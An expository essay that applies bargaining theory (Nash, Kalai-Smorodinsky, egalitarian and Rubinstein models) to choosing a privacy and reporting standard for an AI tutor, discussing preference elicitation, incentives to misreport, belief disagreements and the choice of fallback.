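The tutor example shows how the proof works. We first change each party's unit so that B, which has the largest product, is worth 1 to everyone. This means dividing the school's gains by 50, the pupils' by 25 and the parents' by 35. A then becomes (1.4, 0.4, 1.14), which adds up to 2.94, and C becomes (0.6, 1.2, 0.86), which adds up to 2.66. No standard or lottery adds up to more than 3, which is B's total.

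Suppose the parties could have any combination of gains that adds up to 3 or less. They are interchangeable in this larger set, so symmetry requires equal gains, and efficiency requires the largest equal gains possible, which are (1, 1, 1). The real options all belong to this larger set and include (1, 1, 1), so by independence the parties should choose it from the real options too. Scale invariance then lets us return to the original units, where (1, 1, 1) is B.

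The other totals stay below 3 because B has the largest product. If some agreement had a larger total, a lottery that gave that agreement a small chance and otherwise kept B would have a larger product than B. This argument requires the set to be convex, so that it includes the lottery.

The options can also be compared by adding up the percentage changes in each group's gain. Moving from B to A raises the school's gain by 40% and the parents' by 14% but cuts the pupils' by 60%, for a net loss of 6 percentage points. Moving from B to C raises the pupils' gain by 20% but cuts the school's by 40% and the parents' by 14%, for a net loss of 34 points. For every possible move away from the Nash solution, the percentage losses add up to at least as much as the percentage gains.

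### What happens when the units change

If the analyst had recorded the pupils' utilities in units a quarter of the size, all their numbers would be four times as large. The pupils would still have the same preferences and accept the same lotteries.

| Standard for the tutor | School | Pupils (× 4) | Parents | Sum | Product | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass on everything | 70 | 40 | 40 | 150 | 112,000 | 40 |
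| B: weekly progress and danger | 50 | 100 | 35 | 185 | 175,000 | 35 |
| C: danger only | 30 | 120 | 30 | 180 | 108,000 | 30 |

B now has the largest sum, instead of A. The rule that protects whoever gains least now selects A instead of C. A is the standard the pupils like least, but the larger figures for their gains make them look well off. Every product is four times as large as before, so the order is unchanged and B still has the largest product.

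A rule that adds up gains or compares their sizes therefore requires *interpersonal comparison of utility*, which means measuring different people's utilities on a common scale. Nash's rule doesn't need a common scale. In his example, two people called Bill and Jack barter a few possessions, and at the solution Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. This doesn't mean that Bill did better, because Nash could have doubled all of Jack's numbers or halved all of Bill's without changing the trade.

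Scale invariance is an advantage only if the sizes of the utilities carry no information. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) considers cases where they do, such as when utilities measure how much each person would pay to bring about an outcome. The paper then drops scale invariance, makes one further change to its axioms, and arrives at the sum of utilities. When utilities measure willingness to pay, this sum equals economic surplus, a common measure of welfare. But willingness to pay is a questionable scale for an AI system with rich and poor users, since a rich user can outbid a poor one over something that matters much more to the poor one.

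*Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) goes further and claims that any theory of compromise needs to compare utility between people. Its example is the quarrel between Julius Caesar and his fellow consul Bibulus in 59 BC. The paper puts the two men's utilities on a common scale and defines a compromise as the policy that gives the most utility to whichever man is less satisfied.

Nash's rule needs no common scale, so it is a counterexample if the claim is about inputs. But it still trades one party's interests against another's, because it treats a 10% rise in one party's gain as making up for a 10% fall in another's. Someone who thinks this exchange rate is wrong will not accept it just because the formula produced it without comparing utilities. Suppose the pupils care four times as much as the first table suggests, perhaps because a leaked message could ruin a friendship. Nash's rule would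 still choose the same standard, and a utilitarian would object that it leaves out the most important fact in the case.

If the parties can pay each other in something they all value equally, the dispute mostly disappears. Nash showed that two bargainers with money choose the option with the largest total and split the profit equally. In the first table, the three parties would adopt A and split the 120 equally, gaining 40 each, which also gives the largest product and the largest minimum. Few AI standards allow such payments. For example, a school has no simple way to compensate pupils for having their messages read.

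### The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) shows that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution for two parties. It replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with *monotonicity*, the requirement that, roughly, a party should not lose when its options improve.

Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose two parties can choose gains of (100, 0), (0, 100) or (75, 75), or a lottery over them. The product of their gains is largest at (75, 75). Somebody then suggests a new standard worth (100, 70). For any given gain to the first party, the second can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. But the largest product is now 7,000, at (100, 70), so the second party gets 5 less because its options improved.

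The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule avoids this by giving all parties the same fraction of their best gain and making that fraction as large as possible. A party's best gain is the most it could get above its fallback without leaving any other party below its own fallback. Here that is 100 for each party, with or without the new standard. The rule picks (75, 75) from the original options. Once the new standard is available, it picks about (77, 77), using a lottery between (100, 70) and (0, 100), so neither party loses from the new option.

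In the tutor example, the best gains are 70 for the school, 30 for the pupils and 40 for the parents. With three parties, it can be impossible to give everyone the same fraction of their best gain without waste, so the natural extension is to make the smallest fraction as large as possible. Under B, the school gets 71% of its best gain, the pupils 83% and the parents 88%. A leaves the pupils with 33%, and C leaves the school with 43%, so the rule picks B. A lottery with a 15% chance of A and an 85% chance of B would do slightly better, giving everyone at least 76%. Changing the units in which gains are measured doesn't affect the result, because fractions have no units.

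The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has its own weakness, because extreme proposals can influence the result. Suppose somebody adds standard D, under which the tutor reports nothing and also does the pupils' homework. The pupils gain 70, while the school and the parents are no better off than with no tutor. Nobody expects D to be adopted, but it raises the pupils' best gain from 30 to 70, so B now gives them only 36% of their best gain. If the parties must settle on a single standard, the rule now selects C, where the smallest fraction any party gets of its best gain is 43%. Nash's rule still selects B, even if lotteries are allowed.

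Defenders of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would reply that the pupils have given up more by renouncing D, and so deserve more in return. That argument has some force when two companies bargain and each holds a valuable option, but less when the people who draw up the list of standards can change the result by adding an absurd one.

Scaling each party's best gain to 1 can also stop the sum from depending on units. *Rational Bargaining* gives axioms for a weighted version of this approach, known as relative utilitarianism. With equal weights, it scores A at 2.33, B at 2.42 and C at 2.18, so it also picks B. Like the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, it is sensitive to extreme proposals, but adding D shifts its choice in the opposite direction, from B to A.

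The *egalitarian* rule, which Kalai set out two years later, satisfies independence and monotonicity but not scale invariance. It gives all parties the largest equal gains possible. Where equal gains are impossible or wasteful, the usual version maximizes the smallest gain. In the first table it picks C, which gives the pupils 5 more than B but the school 20 less and the parents 5 less. Whether that trade-off is reasonable depends on the common scale, which the developer has to defend.

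| Rule | What it maximizes | Choice | Choice after the pupils' numbers are multiplied by 4 | Axioms it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Product of gains | B | B | Monotonicity |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Smallest fraction of a party's best gain | B | B | Independence |
| Egalitarian | Smallest gain | C | A | Scale invariance |
| Sum | Total gain | A | B | Scale invariance, monotonicity |

Three of these rules belong to one family, which scores an agreement by adding up *u*^(1 − *α*)/(1 − *α*) over all the parties, where *u* is a party's gain and *α* sets how much inequality matters. When *α* is 0, the score is the sum of the gains. As *α* approaches 1, the score ranks agreements in the same order as the product, and as *α* grows without limit, the ranking comes to depend only on the smallest gain. In the first table, B is best for every *α* from about 0.4 to almost 6. A developer who is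 unsure how much weight to give inequality could therefore still be fairly confident in B, provided the scale is right.

### A negotiation that ends at the Nash solution

The axioms describe a good agreement but not how anyone would reach it. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a negotiation in which selfish parties end up close to Nash's answer. Two parties divide a prize of size 1. One makes an offer, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next offer a day later. They can go on like this forever, but a share received tomorrow is worth only *d* times as much as the same share today, where *d* (which no longer stands for the fallback) is a number slightly below 1.

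To find the result, let *x* be the share that a party can secure when it is its turn to make an offer. The other party could refuse, wait a day and secure *x* for itself, which is worth *dx* today. It will therefore accept *dx* now and nothing less. The party making the offer keeps the rest, so

*x* = 1 − *dx*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + *d*).

Whoever goes first gets 52.6% of the prize if *d* is 0.9 and 50.3% if *d* is 0.99. As *d* approaches 1, delay matters less and the advantage of going first disappears, which leaves the equal split given by Nash's rule.

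The argument also works when the parties bargain over standards, whose gains do not have to add up to a fixed total. Suppose the first party's offer would give gains (*x*₁, *x*₂) and the second party's offer would give (*y*₁, *y*₂). Each offer leaves the other side just willing to accept, so *x*₂ = *dy*₂ and *y*₁ = *dx*₁. Both offers therefore have the same product of gains, *x*₁*x*₂ = *y*₁*y*₂. Two different efficient agreements with equal products lie on either side of the agreement with the largest product, so the offers converge to that agreement as *d* approaches 1.

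This gives some reason to think that Nash's solution can predict real bargains as well as recommend fair ones, but the prediction depends on the parties being equally patient. If one party has a *d* of 0.99 and the other 0.98, the more patient one gets about 67% when it goes first. A school that can wait another year for an AI tutor would have this kind of advantage over a pupil with exams next month. A forecast of their negotiation should include that advantage, but an ideal bargain, in which everyone has unlimited time, should probably leave it out.

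Rubinstein's result also requires that there be only two parties. If three or more must all consent, the same kind of game has many equilibria, and patient parties could end up with almost any division. Most AI standards affect more than two parties, and for those standards this model provides weaker support than the axioms do.

### Computing the product for many parties

Multiplying gains becomes awkward when there are many parties. If a thousand people each gain 30, the product has 1,478 digits, far more than the usual number format on a computer can hold. Analysts therefore add logarithms instead:

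log(*u*₁ − *d*₁) + log(*u*₂ − *d*₂) + … + log(*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ).

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the agreement with the largest sum of logarithms also has the largest product. With natural logarithms, the sums in the tutor example are 10.24 for A, 10.69 for B and 10.20 for C. The log form also shows how the rule treats inequality. Doubling one party's gain from 10 to 20 counts as much as doubling another's from 35 to 70.

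The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an agreement cannot be chosen if any party gains nothing from it, however much the others would benefit. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) deals with this by requiring every payoff to be at least slightly above zero. It then searches for the best agreement with a standard optimization method. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine use only utilities of 1 or more and set the fallback at 1, so they multiply the parties' full utilities rather than their gains above the fallback.

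Another shortcut is to replace zeros with a tiny number, but the size of that number can decide the result. Suppose one standard gives 100 parties a gain of 10 each, while another gives 99 of them 11 and the last one nothing. If the analyst replaces the zero with 0.001 and adds up the natural logarithms of the gains, the second standard wins by 230.5 to 230.3. If the analyst uses 0.0001, it loses by 228.2 to 230.3. This seemingly technical choice can therefore decide whether a majority may sacrifice one person for a small benefit. A developer should make the choice openly or exclude agreements that leave any party with no gain.

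An actual negotiation among a thousand parties is hard to imagine, and with that many the Nash product works more like a measure of social welfare. It has a separate justification in that role. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025), a paper on allocating scarce resources, presents it as the only welfare function that meets an efficiency condition and an independence condition when utilities cannot be compared between people. A developer could accept this justification and still doubt that the result is an agreement.

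### Which rule do people prefer?

Moore, Choi and Levine asked people directly about results, instead of relying on intuitions about abstract conditions as axioms do. Participants read that a local health department was considering three proposals that would affect three groups of equal size, and chose the "best compromise". Depending on the version, the benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives.

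In one case, a proposal would save one group $1 a visit and the other two $101 each, while another would save every group $51. The unequal proposal scores higher if the savings are added (203 to 153), but the equal one scores higher if they are multiplied (132,651 to 10,201).

The researchers generated every case of this kind in which each outcome was 1, 51 or 101. The two rules disagreed in 162 of 19,657 cases. They drew 18 of these at random and collected 216 responses for each way of presenting the numbers. Some participants saw only text. Others saw an area chart (where the proposal with the largest area has the largest sum), a volume chart (where the largest box has the largest product), or both. A person guessing at random would choose any given proposal 33% of the time.

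| Presentation | Chose the product's proposal when the rules disagreed | Chose the sum's proposal when the rules disagreed | Chose the shared answer when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| Text only | 54% | 17% | 42% |

People clearly preferred proposals based on the product to those based on the sum. The area chart should have pushed them towards the sum, but support for the product was strongest with that chart. Moore and colleagues found the same tendency in a second set of cases, where outcomes ranged from 1 to 101.

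It is less clear why people chose as they did. Without charts, 42% chose the proposal that both rules recommended, while 54% chose the product's proposal when the rules disagreed. If people had been following the product, they should have chosen its proposal about equally often in both kinds of case. They may instead have liked proposals that treated the groups evenly.

A rule that takes the sum and subtracts a penalty for inequality would also explain most of the results. The researchers tested this rule with different penalties, and participants preferred the product wherever the two gave different answers. But at two moderate penalties, the rules agreed in every case tested, so the data can't distinguish them. This makes the experiment good evidence against the plain sum but much weaker evidence for multiplication in particular. Moore and colleagues doubt that participants were multiplying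 in their heads.

The participants were also unusual, since all were US adults who did paid tasks online, and only 646 of 3,239 applicants passed a test of reading the charts. The cases gave participants exact numbers for every group and never varied the fallback, so the study provides little evidence about bargains in which the parties start from unequal positions.

The rules may also disagree only rarely in practice. When the researchers applied both to three existing data sets of moral and social judgments, the answers differed in about 1.5%, 1% and 0.7% of cases. They warn that these rates depend heavily on how the numbers are set up.

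The researchers also tested GPT-4. When given no description of either rule, it chose the product's proposal in 63 of 72 responses. When the rules agreed, it gave the shared answer in only 16 of 40. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. Nobody appears to have replicated the human study. *Perceptions of Compromise*, a conference abstract with the same conclusion, describes an earlier version of the same work, so it is not independent support.

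An older experiment points towards a different rule. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked participants to act as a manager choosing one drink for two guests. Maximizing the happiness of the worse-off guest described their choices best, although the sum and a dislike of inequality also explained some of them. Gates and colleagues did not test the product. In their example of the task, one drink gives the guests 5 and 8 and another gives them 4 and 11. The first drink is better for the worse-off guest, but the second has the higher sum and product. Rerunning the experiment with the product included would be easy and would show whether people prefer it or only want to avoid leaving somebody badly off.

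People's views also depend on whether they think the parties are bargaining. In *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025) asked outsiders for the morally best way to split a fixed amount between two unequally placed parties. When the parties were negotiating, or could trade with someone else instead, most judgments strongly favored the party with the advantage, as standard bargaining models predict. When the money was a donation, people instead favored equality or the worse-off party. A developer who asked the public to approve a standard for the AI tutor could therefore get different answers depending on whether they described it as a deal between the school and its pupils or as a service provided to both.

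## Can the parties' preferences be known well enough?

The parties' gains in the AI tutor example were invented. A real school would have to find out what they are, and Nash's rule requires more information than people usually reveal about their preferences. An analyst must know how strongly each party prefers each standard to having no tutor, on a scale that also reflects the party's attitude to risk.

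Knowing how each party ranks the options is not enough. Suppose the pupils like C best (report only signs of danger), then B (report weekly progress and signs of danger), then A (pass on everything). Any of the pupils' gains in the table below would fit that ranking. The other parties' gains are the same in every case.

| Pupils' gains under A, B, C | Product for A | Product for B | Product for C | Nash's choice |
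|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 25, 30 | 28,000 | 43,750 | 27,000 | B |
| 25, 28, 30 | 70,000 | 49,000 | 27,000 | A |
| 5, 10, 30 | 14,000 | 17,500 | 27,000 | C |

The same ranking can lead to any of the three standards. An opinion such as "I don't want teachers to read my messages" is also consistent with all three rows.

### Measuring preferences with lotteries

The classic way to measure strength of preference is to offer choices between lotteries. The analyst gives the pupil's fallback a utility of 0 and his favourite standard, C, a utility of 100. The pupil then chooses between B for certain and a lottery that yields C with probability *p* and otherwise no tutor. The analyst varies *p* until the pupil finds the two equally good. If that happens at 83%, the utility of B is

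0.83 × 100 + 0.17 × 0 = 83.

If the answer to the same question about A is 33%, the utility of A is 33. Apart from rounding, these utilities are the gains in the first row of the table, expressed in different units.

The answers don't have to be exact. Preferences are known well enough for a decision when the remaining error could not change it. With these figures, B remains the choice under Nash's rule unless the pupils' answer for A rises above 52% or their answer for B falls below 53%. That margin is wide, but it would be much narrower if two standards had nearly equal products. An error of a given size also matters more when the gain is small. Understating the pupils' gain under A by 5 units halves the product for A, while understating the school's gain by the same amount lowers it by only 7%.

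Lottery questions are hard to answer, though. Many people give extra weight to a guaranteed outcome, which distorts the result, and few pupils have ever thought about a 60% chance of a privacy rule. The number of questions is also a problem, since a tutor with eight on-or-off settings has 256 possible standards and nobody will answer a series of lottery questions about each. The usual remedy is to ask about a sample of standards and predict the rest with a statistical model.

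### Virtual democracy

The best-developed precedent is *virtual democracy*, in which software learns each person's preferences from past choices, predicts how they would vote on a new question, and counts the predicted votes. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues built such a system for self-driving cars whose brakes have failed (*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, 2017). They used data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide which of two accidents a car should cause. For example, the car might hit a wall and kill its three passengers, or swerve and kill an athlete and his dog crossing on a red light.

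The software describes each accident by 23 features, such as how many people of each type would die and whether they were crossing legally. It then learns a weight for each feature from a voter's answers. An accident's average utility for that voter is the weighted sum of its features, and the utility on any one occasion varies randomly around this average. The probability that the voter chooses accident *x* over accident *z* is therefore

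Φ(*β* · (*x* − *z*)),

where *β* is the voter's list of weights and Φ converts the difference in average utility into a probability, using the normal distribution. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1.28 gives 90%. The software picks the weights that make the voter's actual answers most likely.

A car about to crash has no time to run more than a million models of individual people's preferences, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the models' weights in advance. The car picks the accident with the highest score under the averaged weights. They proved that many common voting rules would allow the same choice when applied to the preferences the averaged model predicts.

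"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" reports two tests of accuracy. The first used 20 simulated voters whose true weights were known. When choosing from five options, the learned models picked the same winner as the true ones 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% with 100. Moral Machine visitors made only about 14 comparisons each. The second test used the real data from 1.3 million people. The averaged model picked the same winner as the separate voter models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. This shows that averaging loses little, but not that the voter models are right. The researchers could not check the predictions against real votes, because nobody knows how those people would have voted on the test cases.

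The learned utilities also can't be used directly in a product of gains, because their size depends on how consistently a person answers. Someone who spares the younger victim 90% of the time is assigned a utility difference of 1.28 between the two options, while someone who does so 60% of the time is assigned 0.25. The first person then has five times as much influence on the average for that comparison, perhaps only because they answered more carefully. Noothigattu and colleagues make a related point about a kidney allocation system. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, that doesn't mean the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. The Moral Machine also had no fallback. Its accidents left out probabilities and degrees of harm, so the answers contain no information about attitudes to risk.

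### A food charity builds its own algorithm

A smaller project came closer to testing whether the models represented real people. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food and has volunteers deliver it to organizations such as food pantries. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations helped design an algorithm for deciding who gets each donation. The main conflict was between giving food to those who need it most and keeping the volunteers' journeys short.

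Participants first made 40 to 50 choices between pairs of possible recipients. Software used these choices to learn a model like the ones for the Moral Machine. Many participants then wrote their own scoring rule, for example by giving points for a high poverty rate. Finally, they made 50 new comparisons, saw how well the learned model and their own rule predicted their choices, and chose the one that represented them better.

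For the 14 participants with complete results, the learned models predicted 83% of answers on average and the handwritten rules 78%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The learned models' accuracy varied widely between people, from 56% to 94%. Of the 15 people who chose between their two models, ten picked the learned one.

One participant chose his own rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, over a learned model that predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case choices, so the model's greater accuracy in predicting them did not count in its favour. A staff member found that comparisons made her think about daily logistics, such as travel time, while writing a rule made her think more about income and poverty. She chose the learned model, but the two methods had brought out different preferences in her. An analyst who wants her "true"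 utilities has to decide which method to rely on.

The final algorithm used each person's model to rank all possible recipients and combined the rankings by the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher a voter ranks it. The participants thought some groups should count for more, and on average they gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes. The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. On a scale from 0 (every recipient gets the same number of donations) to 100 (one recipient gets them all), the algorithm scored 42 and the human dispatchers 68. The median journey was slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

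The charity got good results, but they only partly support virtual bargaining. The Borda rule uses rankings, so the project never had to measure how much anyone would gain compared with no agreement. The test on past donations measured fairness and distance, not whether the participants would have agreed to those decisions in a negotiation. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) mentions the same voting scheme as a possible way to govern AI systems assembled from many people's contributions, but its experiments did not include collective governance.

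### Guessing from a profile

If there is no time to question people and no record of their choices, a system can use their age, job or role to guess what they want. A language model told to speak as a 14-year-old pupil makes this kind of guess. Developers have to measure separately how well such a persona matches real pupils.

The charity's staff commonly made the reasonable assumption that volunteers cared most about short journeys. Some did, but others gave the recipients' needs equal weight. One employee suspected she had heard mainly from the volunteers who complained. The staff made this mistake even though they knew and worked with the volunteers, so a system that has only someone's job title could easily make it too.

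Information about a group can improve a model of one person, especially when that person has answered few questions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) mentions an earlier finding that grouping Moral Machine respondents by country made predictions more accurate. The paper cautions that its own results do not show such models are fit for real applications.

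It would make sense for the school to first ask a sample of pupils and parents lottery questions about the few leading standards, then use learned models to extend the answers to similar standards, and use profiles only for people it cannot reach. Its estimates of those people's preferences should have the widest margin of error.

### Reasons to misreport

People who know that their answers will decide the outcome may have a reason to distort them. Suppose the first row of the table gives the pupils' true gains. If they report the third row instead, Nash's rule switches from B to C. The pupils' real gain rises from 25 to 30, while the school's falls from 50 to 30. The false report changes the choice because it changes the ratios between the pupils' numbers. Multiplying all their true numbers by four would not change it, because Nash's rule is scale invariant.

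A party can also claim that a standard it merely dislikes is worse than having no tutor. If the pupils say this about A and B, and the school says it about B and C, no standard is left that everyone claims to accept. The school then goes without a tutor, although any of the three standards would have benefited everybody.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no set of rules can fully solve this problem in a simple kind of trade. A seller owns an object that a buyer may want. Each knows only what the object is worth to them, the two values are independent, and either could be higher. Both sides care only about their expected profit. In this setting, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more while also making honesty worthwhile, leaving both sides free to stay out, and needing no outside money.

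For example, suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The best procedure that meets the other conditions produces a sale only if the buyer's value is at least 25 higher. About 44% of the pairs who could profit from a trade then fail to make one, which wastes about 16% of the possible gains. An outside subsidy could remove the obstacle, as could knowing in advance that the buyer's value is higher.

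The theorem is about trade with money, so it doesn't apply directly to a school choosing a privacy rule. But getting people to report their preferences honestly is no easier without money, because payments are the main tool economists use to make honesty worthwhile.

One proposal from the AI alignment community is to give each user an AI advocate that learns what the user wants and then bargains for them. Users would have no reason to lie to their own advocate, since a misinformed advocate would argue for the wrong thing. Skilled bargainers would also lose their advantage. The proposal's originator concedes that it would not produce the ideal bargain, because each advocate still has its client's incentive to mislead the others. An advocate could claim that an acceptable standard is worse than no agreement, after weighing the possible benefit against the risk that talks collapse. Such bluffing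 is more worthwhile when the consequences of failure are milder. Losing an AI tutor is fairly mild, so the school's advocates would probably bluff often.

A system could instead learn from choices people made before they knew a bargain would use them, because nobody could have slanted those choices to influence the bargain. But pupils' past behaviour may contain little information about how they would value rules for a kind of tutor they have never used.

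### Preferences that change during discussion

Even honest people can change their minds when they hear from others. In *Negotiative Alignment*, Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025) studied this with 35 residents of Montreal, including wheelchair users, older people and LGBTQIA2+ people. Twelve of them rated pictures of 20 streets on their own, from 1 to 4 for inclusivity, accessibility, appearance and practicality, then discussed their ratings in three focus groups of three to five people.

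Discussion resolved some disagreements about facts, such as whether a street had ramps, but disagreements rooted in identity or experience persisted. Wheelchair users rated one street 1 for accessibility, while some LGBTQIA2+ participants gave it a 4. LGBTQIA2+ participants often preferred lively streets, which older participants tended to dislike because of the noise and crowds.

Mushkani and colleagues propose *negotiative alignment*, a method that keeps such disagreements visible instead of averaging them away. In their small prototype, software compared six groups' ratings of one street for inclusivity and gave more weight to groups far from the current consensus. The plain average was 2.07, and the score was 2.22 after one round of reweighting and 2.20 after a second. The participants' own group rating was 2.6, so reweighting closed only about a quarter of the gap between the plain average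 and their rating.

Five of the six groups had rated the street 2 or lower, and one had rated it 3. If the other five were weighted equally, the group that rated it 3 would need about 64% of the total weight to produce a score of 2.6. More likely, people changed their ratings as they talked, which no reweighting of their original answers can reproduce. The evidence is limited, because it covers one street and each demographic group had only two members. Still, it illustrates a general problem for a system that predicts agreements from preferences recorded beforehand.

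In their instructions to language models, Levine and colleagues assume that the bargainers are perfectly informed, so a pupil's mistaken belief that teachers can read every message should not count. A developer can correct such mistakes by explaining how the tutor works before asking people about it. Choosing which preferences to use is harder when discussion changes what people care about. A parent might give up a demand after hearing a pupil describe being watched, or merely because other parents disapproved. An ideal bargain should probably include the first change and leave out the second, but the parent's new answer looks the same in both cases.

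### Disagreement about what will happen

Some factual disagreements remain after discussion because they concern the future. The school may expect the tutor to raise few false alarms, while the parents expect many. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) showed that such differences change which agreements are Pareto efficient.

In one example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If they agree to split it, each gets 20. If they instead agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this agreement to splitting the cake.

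If the parties had the same beliefs, every efficient policy would maximize a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights, as the economist John Harsanyi showed. When their beliefs differ, the weights have to change as events unfold. Critch and Russell proved that an efficient system multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the system has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, her weight becomes nine times his. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20 for a split. The bet is attractive only if both are more than two-thirds sure of their colour. At 60%, each would expect 18 from it, less than the 20 from a split. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* deals with the same shift in priorities.

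In the school, a similar agreement could let the tutor report more if false alarms turn out to be rare and less if they turn out to be common. Each side would accept it because it expects the false alarm rate to favor its position. This could produce an agreement when negotiation would otherwise fail, and in this case the rule would also make sense to a neutral observer.

The cake bet is harder to defend. Whatever the true probability of red, the bet gives one person 30 and the other nothing, while a split gives them 40 in total. Both expect to do better with the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong. A virtual bargain between perfectly informed people would not include the bet, but a system would have to decide whose forecast to trust in order to leave it out. A system that keeps the bet respects what the parties believe, but it also exploits somebody's mistake.

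Critch and Russell also assume that each party knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to revise its own view. But many real disagreements would shrink once people compared their evidence. The loser must also honour the deal, but Bob has little reason to do so after the robot gives Alice the whole cake.

### Disagreement about the negotiation itself

The parties may also understand their bargaining situation differently. The school might think it could easily buy another tutor, while the parents think the school is bluffing. Clifton (2021) describes in *Collaborative game specification* how such differences can lead to conflict even when everyone would prefer a deal.

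His example is a version of Chicken, a game in which each of two players can insist or give way, and both lose badly if both insist. Each of the two good outcomes favours a different player. The players intend to choose the one with the higher total payoff, but they estimate the payoffs separately and with random errors. If each player estimates that the outcome favouring them has the higher total, both insist. This happens a quarter of the time, even though neither is trying to favour themselves.

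Clifton suggests that the players first agree on a description of the game. Each reports its estimates, and they use the average to choose an outcome. To discourage lying, each refuses to cooperate if the other's report differs too much from its own. But honest estimates sometimes differ that much too, so cooperation can still fail between honest players.

A single AI system that computes the whole bargain avoids this kind of clash because it uses only one description of the situation, but the parties may not accept that description. If the system assumes that the school has no other tutor to turn to, but the school believes it has one, the school will see the result as a deal it would never have signed. If each party had a separate advocate, the advocates would face Clifton's problem directly and would need to agree on what they were bargaining over before they could bargain.

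## Who is a party, and what happens without agreement?

If the school says it could easily buy another tutor, it is making a claim about its fallback. Nash's rule measures every gain from the fallback, so changing the fallback can change the outcome even if everyone's views on the standards stay the same. Adding or removing a party can also change the outcome. The formula doesn't specify the fallback or the parties, so whoever designs the procedure has to choose both.

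In their proposal for AI alignment, Levine and colleagues measure gains against a "non-cooperative baseline" and also say that each person should do better than their "best outside option". They don't specify how to determine either, and the two can differ. For an employee whose office is getting an AI assistant, the baseline might be the same job without the assistant, while the best outside option might be a job at another firm.

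### Four possible fallbacks

So far, failing to agree has meant having no tutor. Compared with that outcome, the gains to the school, the pupils and the parents are (70, 10, 40) under A, where the tutor passes on everything, (50, 25, 35) under B, where it passes on weekly progress and signs of danger, and (30, 30, 30) under C, where it passes on only signs of danger. A designer could defend at least three other fallbacks, and they lead to different results.

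| What happens without agreement | Fallback for school, pupils, parents | Nash's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The school has no tutor | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| The tutor follows the developer's default, which is A | 70, 10, 40 | A |
| The tutor follows current law, which in this example allows only C | 30, 30, 30 | C |
| Each group gets a separate system | 45, 5, 10 | A |

If the developer's default is A, the school would lose 20 and the parents 5 by moving to B, so both would refuse. They would lose more by moving to C, so the default becomes the agreement. The same would happen with B or C as the default, because all three standards are Pareto efficient. Only a payment or a new standard that everybody prefers could get the parties to leave the default.

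Each fallback favours somebody. Having no tutor favours people who can easily do without one, such as pupils whose parents pay for private lessons. The developer can set its default before bargaining starts, so that default favours the developer and the customers it wants to please. Current law favours people who already have legal rights in the matter. Separate systems favour groups with the money and skill to get a good one. In the last row, the school buys monitoring software worth 45 to it, the pupils use a free chatbot, and the parents use a homework app. C would leave the school worse off than its own software does. The product of gains is 3,750 for A and 2,500 for B.

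When the bargain is a forecast, the fallback should be what would actually happen without agreement. If a company will release its system whatever the parties decide, using "no deployment" as the fallback makes the agreement look more beneficial than it is. For an ideal bargain, no fact determines the fallback, so the designer needs a moral argument for choosing one.

### When one party's alternative improves

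Suppose the town library offers pupils a confidential homework service that is worth 20 to them and will close if the school adopts the tutor. This service raises the pupils' fallback by 20, so their gain under every standard falls by 20.

| Standard | School | Pupils | Parents | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass on everything | 70 | −10 | 40 | Pupils refuse |
| B: weekly progress and danger | 50 | 5 | 35 | 8,750 |
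| C: danger only | 30 | 10 | 30 | 9,000 |

Nash's choice moves from B to C, although the pupils like each standard as much as before. Their gain under B has fallen from 83% to 50% of their gain under C. If the parties accept lotteries, the choice shifts less abruptly, from B for certain to a lottery with about a 48% chance of B and a 52% chance of C. The expected gains are then about (39.6, 7.6, 32.4), with a product of about 9,750.

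In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine and colleagues describe the same effect in labour disputes. Managers who can easily hire other workers get a better deal, as do workers who can easily find other jobs. Someone who would go hungry without an agreement can expect less from it than someone who would barely be affected.

### Threats and power

A party can also gain by making the fallback worse for somebody else. Nash extended his theory to cover this in 1953. Each of two parties announces and commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and they then bargain with the result of those two threats as their fallback. A threat can therefore affect the agreement without anybody carrying it out.

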